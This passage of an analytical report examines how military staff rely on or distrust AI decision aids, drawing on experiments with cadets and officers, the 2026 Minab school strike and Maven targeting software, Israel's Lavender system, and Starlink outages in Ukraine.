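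In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets did the task differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

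| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often people followed wrong advice. The advice was correct or wrong at random, so people could make this mistake in only about half the rounds. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates roughly doubled. The cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

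Even the higher rates understate how often people who started with the right answer switched after receiving wrong advice, because those rates include rounds in which someone's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but they appear to have kept all rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 they analysed. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 in the table.

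So the analysis seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice. This would also explain why the rate was so similar in both groups and so close to half.

By a rough estimate, most of the 229 "rejections" could be rounds in which the cadets already agreed with the advice. If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, and the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, as they were in practice rounds, they would already have agreed with the advice in about 199 of those 258 rounds. That would leave only about 30 real rejections, or about half of the 59 rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong answer. That would still be a lot of good advice to turn down, but the sample would be very small. The claim that aversion was much more common than automation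 bias doesn't hold up unless the researchers can show that they excluded cadets who already agreed.

Members of the public were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, barely better than guessing. By the first section's test, someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so some of the 143 switches may have been sensible. But practice scores didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so they probably don't explain the gap between the groups.

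The cadets seem to have paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was "extensively" tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Neither group responded significantly differently to the AI than to the human analyst. The errors may therefore reflect a general willingness to take advice more than a special trust in machines.

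West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study didn't isolate its effect. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely familiar. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

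### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the decision to approve an attack than studies of identifying aircraft in pictures do. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

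*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes experiments that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

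This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, because a gap in approval rates doesn't show whether the rejected advice was right. Suppose participants approved 80 percent of strikes recommended by people and 65 percent of those recommended by software, but only half the strikes in each group were justified. They would have approved too many of both, and their greater suspicion of the software would have brought their approval rate closer to the share that was justified.

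The effect of explanations is just as hard to judge from approval rates. A good explanation gives an officer something to check, such as the date of a photograph or the source of a phone number, but it can also make a bad recommendation sound convincing. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. To test whether they also led to better decisions, a study would need to include some well-explained but wrong recommendations and see whether participants caught them.

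The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* calls a project by the same three researchers an experimental survey. Survey participants know that their decision on a strike won't kill anyone or leave a patrol without help. They also know that researchers will see their answers, which may make them more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

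Senior American officers have expressed similar caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for high-level decisions. They trusted it more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, and when people kept some control. But the survey measured attitudes, which may not predict how officers would act. The pilots who shut down an engine also had sensible views about when to believe a fire message, but they didn't act on them.

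### Aids that label or draw attention

Some aids label what is on the screen without recommending an action. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested such labels on 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching or walking past. The stranger might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct labels that looked like the output of AI software, some had wrong labels and some had none. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

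The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them. Skitka's students followed the aid despite a similar warning, but they had to take their attention off the joystick task to check a gauge, while the trainees were already looking at the person they had to judge.

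The experiment found no significant effect from the labels, but a larger one might have found a useful benefit or a harmful effect. In one set of clips, the results are consistent with correct labels doing anything from cutting the odds of a right decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them.

The trainees may also have trusted their own eyes too much. In the sharper version of the first set of clips, they did far worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. They decided correctly about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera, if the published estimates come from a standard logistic model. A correct "camera" label could have prevented many mistaken shootings if the trainees had paid attention to it. This looks more like algorithm aversion than the Israeli result does, because these researchers had defined a right answer.

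*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested an aid that only directed attention. Twenty-five military students acted as mission commanders protecting a convoy with three simulated drones. They had to follow several large displays and were twice called away to do something else. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked. If a drone was destroyed, for example, and the student didn't look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, the system highlighted that part with a message or a flashing box.

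The students performed significantly better with these cues than without them. Because the cues appeared only when someone had missed something, they did not otherwise add to the clutter. This kind of aid addresses errors of omission, which Skitka's lesson did not reduce.

Jei and colleagues didn't test what happens when the aid misses something. Their software ran alongside a simulation in which every important event was known, whereas a real system can highlight only what its sensors and rules detect. Afterwards, 88 percent of the students said they hadn't noticed the cues. That suggests the cues weren't distracting, but people who don't know they are getting help are unlikely to notice when it stops.

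### Why people relied on some aids and not others

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, and the survey reminded them of it before they made a final choice. Having committed to an answer may have made them more reluctant to change it. Skitka's students got an instruction and had to respond while doing something else, without first making up their own minds. A staff officer who opens a list of targets that software has already identified is closer to the students' position, even if his training is closer to the cadets'.

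High stakes can make people more likely to reject a machine's recommendation or more likely to accept it. In the Israeli experiments, participants were most suspicious of the software when many civilians could be hurt, and refusing a strike probably looked like the cautious choice. A pilot who gets a fire warning feels pressure to act, even if he would say later that waiting was safer. An air-defence crew that sees a missile label is in a similar position, because they could die if they hold fire. The same crew might therefore distrust software that proposes a planned strike and still believe it too readily when it warns of an attack.

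Time pressure is a likely cause of automation bias, and Horowitz and Kahn treat its effect as well established. Their experiment can't isolate that effect, because respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and the shorter rounds also hid more of it. People who followed advice in those rounds may have been short of time or unable to see enough of the aircraft.

People who feel responsible for mistakes also seem to make fewer of them, but telling people they are responsible may not have the same effect. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility. Careful people may simply be more likely both to feel responsible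 and to check. If so, a rule that the officer remains responsible for every strike won't necessarily make a careless officer look at the evidence.

### What a single session leaves out

Small error rates add up when a staff uses a tool every day. Suppose a headquarters gets 200 recommendations a day and 5 percent of them are wrong. If its officers follow wrong advice 8 percent of the time, about the same rate as the cadets, they would act on about 11 wrong recommendations in two weeks.

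That rate will probably change over two weeks. If the tool seems to work well, the officers may check it less, as the reliability paradox suggests. A visible failure can have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. One mistake on the third day might lead a staff to ignore good advice for the rest of the week.

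People in a real headquarters may also never find out whether the tool was right. If they strike a building on its advice and find no enemy there, they may learn of one error. If they reject a correct recommendation, they may not learn that it was correct, because nobody may search the building. The staff would then see more of the harm from trusting the tool too much than from trusting it too little, and could come to distrust it more than its record justifies. If nobody investigates the strikes either, the staff might conclude that the tool is always right.

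Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, and in a large staff it is easy to assume that somebody else has already checked. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test the effect of standing procedures that demand too much trust in an algorithm. An officer in a command post who rejects the AI's advice may have to explain to an impatient commander why the strike is late, whereas a cadet taking a survey can reject it with one click.

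## Approving targets with AI-supported targeting software

In the experiments on targeting advice, people judged one recommendation at a time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American intelligence still listed one of them, an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, as a naval facility. US Central Command (CENTCOM) had prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, so people soon argued about whether the software was to blame.

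### From a stored record to an approved strike

A planned strike on a building can start with a database entry that is years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, oversees the main database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

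Planners first nominate a site, meaning they propose it as a target because hitting it would serve the operation. They can do much of this long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Minab compound was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades.

Someone then has to verify that the site is still in military use. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer satellite imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). CENTCOM's officers are also responsible for checking what DIA sends them. Target vetting, a further check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional under US doctrine.

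Specialists may next estimate the harm to civilians. They map who lives and works nearby, assess how many people are likely to be there, and look for less dangerous ways to carry out the strike. This step isn't mandatory either, though it had become routine. Lawyers then review the target, and a commander approves it. Reviewers normally check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The laws of war require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after Minab.

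These steps give several people a chance to catch a mistake, but they help much less if everyone uses the same information. Suppose four reviewers each catch 80 percent of misclassified sites. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that such a site gets past all four is

$$0.2^4 = 0.16\%.$$

If the last three reviewers accept the first one's conclusion, a misclassified site still has a 20 percent chance of getting through. With ten such sites on a list of 1,000, an average of two would get through. A lawyer who reads a file describing a naval headquarters may correctly conclude that a naval headquarters is a lawful target.

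Overreliance can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners ordered the strike, assuming the CIA had verified the site. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three Chinese citizens died.

### What Maven speeds up

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs in one program. Planners can prepare a strike by clicking and dragging. The software can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. It also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

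The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation, reported that staffs in earlier conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* makes a larger but less reliable claim, without giving a source, that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

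Targets can be prepared faster without anyone checking whether a building is still a base. Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to Albergotti, the military's AI mainly helped identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file. Software for comparing old and new satellite images was available, but a human reviewer would normally have had to notice something odd first and ask for the comparison. A site could therefore go through Maven with its old classification unchanged.

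### What is established about Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and The New York Times verified a video of one hitting the naval base next door. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough about the strike. The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the strike, and officials told reporters that a preliminary military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

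The school building was once part of the base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website, according to *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026).

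The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls were already there. The imagery's age alone would not explain the mistake, because a careful look at it should have raised doubts.

The death toll is less certain. The Insider's *What bastard builds a school inside a military base?* cites Iranian officials who gave 168 as the total number of dead. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites state media that gave 168 for children alone, so somebody may have confused the two. The lower counts agree better with each other. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* lists about 120 children and 26 teachers, plus parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy worker, which is consistent with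 a total of just over 150.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Ali and Stewart | 150 students |
| Iranian officials | The Insider | 168 people |
| Iranian state media | Cohen and colleagues | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times | At least 175 people, most of them children |
| Iranian authorities and independent counts | Tehran Times | 156 or more people, including about 120 children |
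| No origin given | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 people, including at least 123 children |

Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and could immediately match some of them with details on body bags and caskets. These matches support part of the lists but don't confirm the total.

### What officials told reporters

The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, so most of the explanation comes from unnamed officials. They agree that the intelligence was old. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that CENTCOM officers created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

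By 2019, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that analysts reviewed the site several more times but nobody updated that database. As in the Uruzgan strike of 2010, somebody had information that could have stopped the attack, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

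The officials also said the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left CENTCOM less time to finalise its targets. The Guard's navy was high on the target list, although DIA had historically focused more on Iran's missiles.

Cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed another possible check. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that in 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which the Trump administration ended in 2025. Some staff remained, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the cuts reduced several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and CENTCOM's team from ten people to one.

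Nobody from that team reviewed Minab. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so more staff might not have helped unless that decision had also changed. It is also unclear whether a review would have exposed the mistake. Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, but they were talking about the past year as a whole, and that claim is easier to support than one about Minab alone.

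In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

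Officials involved in the investigation also told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. These personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

The published accounts of ignored warnings and missing warnings are hard to reconcile, and they don't establish whether the alerts appeared in Maven or only in another database. If the alerts appeared in Maven, the staff were right to expect them, and the failure lay with whoever bypassed them. If they appeared only in another database, staff who checked Maven alone may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

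A missing warning is easier to fix than one that commanders ignore. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since enabled Maven to recheck the intelligence and flag problems that people may have missed, and it has already caught some anomalies. But commanders who bypass one warning may bypass the next, especially if most targets on the list carry one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence, and ten of those 600 are misclassified. Staff would recheck an average of 60 targets for every mistake they found. At ten minutes per target, rechecking all 600 would take 100 hours of work, or five hours for 20 analysts.

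Staff who left the checking to Maven made an error of omission. By the first section's test, they relied on Maven too much if they had time to look at a recent picture. Commanders who knowingly bypassed a warning also relied on something they had reason to doubt, but it was an old intelligence record, and they would have made the same mistake with a paper file.

### What remains disputed

Some local people disputed the satellite evidence about how separate the school was from the base. The Insider checked the accounts of six Minab residents. One wrote that the school was inside the base compound, and another said there was a munitions warehouse behind it. A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes that day.

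People briefed on the investigation said DIA's data labelled the school building itself as a military target, so it is unlikely that a stray missile hit the school or that an accurate strike on a neighbouring warehouse damaged it.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A senior American official replied that the United States does not target civilians. Both statements could be true if the attackers believed they were hitting a naval facility but had not done enough to check.

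The Pentagon's handling of the investigation is also in dispute. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official answered that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

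In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report on the Iran school strike, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force its release. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news, citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon still hadn't named the causes of the strike. No news of the report's release had appeared by 4 December.

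### Were people or the software to blame?

In March, the officials who spoke to The New York Times thought the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed people for failing to notice the changes or add them to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

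This account is compatible with the later one from officials involved in the investigation. According to the March reporting, the wrong classification stayed in the database because people had failed to update the entry for years. The later reporting indicates that CENTCOM didn't catch the mistake before the 2026 strike partly because some of the staff who might have caught it expected Maven to do so.

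Albergotti may be right that a well-designed AI check would have found the school. But the software could have prevented the mistake only if someone had set it up to make that check and staff had acted on the result. Palantir's later changes to Maven suggest that such a check was possible and that staff had relied on one before it existed.

Reports also differ on how much the software contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder says Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Both may be describing the same work, because ranking sites from an old list can look like suggesting them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack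 the school.

It is harder to say whether CENTCOM would have hit the school without Maven. The site was already on file as part of a high-priority force, so a staff working more slowly without the software might still have chosen it. But they might also have listed fewer targets or examined each one more closely.

The people giving these accounts have interests to protect. Palantir has a business reason to blame the data, and CENTCOM officers would look better if the software had failed. The officials who spoke later deserve more weight than most of the March sources because they were directly involved in the investigation, but they are anonymous and said they couldn't share everything.

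Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He faulted the command rather than the technology he had helped to introduce, but he also warned in March that people might come to rely too much on machine outputs. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

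### How much time each target gets

If *n* review cells work around the clock and share *N* targets over one day, the time for each target is

$$t = \frac{86{,}400\,n}{N} \text{ seconds}.$$

If 1,000 targets must be reviewed in 24 hours, a single cell has 86 seconds for each. Twenty cells working in parallel have about 29 minutes. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how long anyone spent on Minab, because staff had partly prepared the targets beforehand.

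Cuts to CENTCOM's civilian-harm team left one specialist, who would have had 43 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day. A team of ten would have had about seven minutes per target, which is long enough to look at a recent satellite picture but probably too short to work out who uses a building and when.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping basic checks on targets chosen well in advance. If comparing a new picture of a target with its database entry takes ten minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Schiff's letter says the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

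Lack of review time may be a bigger problem later in a war, when the prepared target list runs out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March that CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets. That averages between 450 and 500 a day, or about three minutes each if a single cell reviewed them all around the clock. A target that appeared that morning would not have had months of preparation, so those three minutes might have to cover the whole review.

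### Lavender and the Gospel

In 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during its war in Gaza. Officers said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The magazine had earlier described another system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

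The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It had been more open about the Gospel, which it described as a way to produce targets quickly.

Approving a target in 20 seconds could be reasonable if another analyst had already spent an hour checking the person's identity and recent activity, but would be far too quick without that check. The officers' testimony and the army's denial conflict on whether anyone did this earlier work, and outsiders can't determine which account is right without the army's records.

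Lavender's error rate is also unverified. Republic World gives it a "10% false positive rate" without naming a source. This could mean that the system wrongly marks 10 percent of all non-militants, or that 10 percent of the people it marks are not militants. In a hypothetical territory with a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, the first meaning implies 97,000 people wrongly marked. The second implies 3,000 if the system marks 30,000 people. The original reporting described errors in about 10 percent of the cases the system marked, which is closer to the second meaning. The figure doesn't show how many of those errors people caught before a strike.

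### Records that would show a real check

A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to the school's place on "the lists of verified targets". If that description is accurate, a "verified" label does not prove that anyone examined the target. Investigators would need records of what the reviewers did.

| Record | What would suggest a real check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
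| Files each reviewer opened, with times | Recent imagery opened before approval | An open file may have sat unread |
| Dates of the newest image and the last review of the site's use | Both are recent | A new image may not reveal who uses a building |
| Warnings, and who dismissed them | A new check or a specific written reason | Staff may paste in the same reason every time |
| Targets rejected or sent back at each stage | Some rejections, with evidence | A clean list produces few rejections |

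The rejection count can be surprisingly informative. Suppose 1 percent of proposed targets are misclassified, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. They should reject about eight in every 1,000. The chance that they would reject none is

$$(1-0.008)^{1000} \approx 0.03\%.$$

A review that rejected nothing would therefore suggest either that the list had far fewer errors than assumed or that the reviewers were catching few of them. To find out which, auditors could recheck a random sample of the approved targets against new evidence. If 10 of 1,000 approved targets were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them.

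The auditors would have to use sources the first reviewers had not relied on, or they could repeat the same mistake. They would also need a copy of each target file as it stood at approval. If CENTCOM kept only the corrected entry for Minab, the auditors could not tell from it whether the officer who approved the strike had seen a warning.

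## Commanding when the network is cut off or carries false data

At Minab the network worked, but an old record led to the strike. Units in Ukraine, by contrast, have often had good data on a server they couldn't reach. Since 2022 both armies there have at times lost the satellite link that carried their video and messages.

### Dead, late and false feeds

When a feed fails completely, the video goes black or the map stops loading, and the staff usually notice and switch to radio. A late feed shows where things were some time ago. A false feed shows things that aren't there or leaves out things that are, because of a fault or enemy deception.

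Late or false data tests a staff's reliance on the digital map more than a lost feed does, because the screen still looks normal. Staff who lose the feed know they must ask the companies where they are, but staff with a late map have to think of asking while the map still seems to show the answer. The timestamp on each icon can reveal late data, but an enemy who plants a false report can give it a current timestamp and make it fit what the staff expect. To catch a false report, the staff need a source the enemy doesn't control, such as a scout on a field telephone.

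Even a dead feed is obvious only if the staff were expecting something. Suppose a company's reports arrive at random, on average *λ* an hour, and the staff start by putting the chance of a broken link at *p*. After *t* hours of silence, the chance that the link is broken is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

If *p* is 5 percent and the company normally reports six times an hour, half an hour of silence raises the chance that the link is broken to 51 percent. If the company normally reports once an hour, the chance is only 8 percent, and it reaches 50 percent after nearly three hours of silence. A commander can therefore mistake a broken link to a quiet sector for a lack of activity there. The watch on USS Gettysburg faced the same ambiguity when a jet sent no IFF reply.

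### What Delta does and how units reach it

Ukraine's shared picture is a system called Delta. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, users type in what they have seen or connect sensors, radars and trackers, and Delta produces a digital map of friendly and enemy positions. Janes reports that commanders at all levels open it on a laptop, tablet or phone. Panfilovych explains in *The Ministry of Defense denied the disinformation of the Russians* that users below the highest level see only part of the data.

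Troops add more than 8 million objects to the Delta combat system's map each month, or about three a second, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Delta also carries over 75,000 video streams a day, and software searches streams from the battlefield for enemy vehicles and soldiers. In early 2026, a new module for managing drone missions replaced two paper report forms.

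The Ukrainian government allowed the military to keep Delta in a cloud outside the country to protect it from Russian cyberattacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). A battalion therefore needs an internet connection to reach the army's map in Delta. At the front, this connection usually comes from a Starlink terminal, a dish that links to SpaceX satellites. The Insider's *No connection* calls Starlink the main communications and command tool across Ukraine's forces.

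If a Ukrainian unit's satellite dish loses its signal, the Delta map, drone video and chat messages can all stop updating at once. Ukrainian troops also use another map program, Kropyva, but it can't receive new reports through that dish either.

### Kherson, 2022

In late September 2022, Ukraine was retaking territory around the southern city of Kherson when its troops lost Starlink. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Elon Musk had ordered the cut (Insurance Journal, 2025). SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine captured the town later in the same counteroffensive.

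Witnesses disagree on how long the outage lasted. Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist in the region, remembered several hours, while the drone expert Maryna Tsirkun remembered several days. Both may be right, since they may have been in different places. Reuters describes what stopped in much more detail than what units did instead.

The troops couldn't tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon and got few explanations. A unit can reasonably wait out a fault, but if the supplier has stopped serving the ground ahead, waiting is useless and the unit needs radios and relays before it advances any further. Tsirkun's group lost the signal when it began to move forward, which was a clue to the real cause, but only to someone who knew that other units were losing it in the same way.

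SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. The outage is better established than the order, because named witnesses described it, while the three sources for the order are anonymous. Reuters also distinguishes this episode from the better-known story that Musk switched off coverage near Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk said there had never been coverage there and that he had refused a request to provide it. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, later conceded that his version of that story was flawed, but several articles since then have repeated it.

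Two years later, Ukrainian units again lost their Starlink-based command system when they crossed into Russia's Kursk region, according to Meduza (2026). SpaceX does not officially operate in Russia, so a planner could have predicted the loss from the units' planned route.

### Two and a half hours in July 2025

On 24 July 2025, a software failure inside SpaceX's network cut off Starlink users around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, announced at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down across the entire front. Service was back by about 1:05 a.m. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes him saying crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations.

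Brovdi's crews kept flying without the internet, but with much less information. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, overstated the loss when he said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Both men wanted alternatives, and Dmitriev called for local networks that don't need the internet.

Brovdi later reported another Starlink outage along the whole front, which began at 7:28 one morning, according to UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation*. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* reports that a Starlink failure in August 2025 also left two dozen US Navy drones drifting at sea for almost an hour.

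Two and a half hours of downtime is about 0.03 percent of a year, and few field radios are that reliable. But years of good service are weak evidence that the link will hold during the next offensive. Accidental faults are as likely on a quiet night as during an attack, while a supplier or government may cut the link on purpose because of an attack. The 2022 cut came in the middle of an offensive.

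### When Russian units lost Starlink

Russian troops had been using smuggled Starlink terminals for communications and, increasingly, to steer drones far behind the front. At the start of February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine stopped this by introducing a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs through Delta and civilians through government services, and SpaceX began deactivating the rest (Kolomychenko, 2026). *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the cut-off to 5 February. The cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because most had registered in time.

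When Russian commanders lost live video from their drones, they also lost much of their ability to correct artillery fire and guide small assault groups between positions. One Russian war reporter wrote that most command posts were "sitting without feeds" and speaking to their soldiers over radios that the Ukrainians could monitor. Soldiers went back to radio sets and field telephones and laid fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) said the Russians had "lost their ability to control the field".

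According to OSW, the Russians relied mainly on such older methods for several days. On 9 February an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister reported that Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. Full recovery was slower, and Ukrainians estimated that the Russians would need up to six months to rebuild their chains of command.

The substitutes were also worse. Russia's Yamal satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. A pilot's command has to go up and down, and so does the picture that shows its effect, which takes

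$$\frac{4 \times 36{,}000 \text{ km}}{300{,}000 \text{ km/s}} \approx 0.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 13 metres in just under half a second. A delay that long makes no difference to a map of battalions but could make a pilot miss a moving truck. The dishes were also large enough to reveal a command post's position. Troops complained that they needed a code to aim the dish and an internet connection to look up the code, which made the backup hardest to set up when they had no other connection.

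The effect on the fighting is hard to judge. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from the 2nd to the 8th. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the count would probably have fallen from its exceptional level on 1 February anyway. Ukraine also retook ground that week, over 200 square kilometres by one calculation and 49 by a more cautious one. It had moved large forces to the area, which may account for part of the gain.

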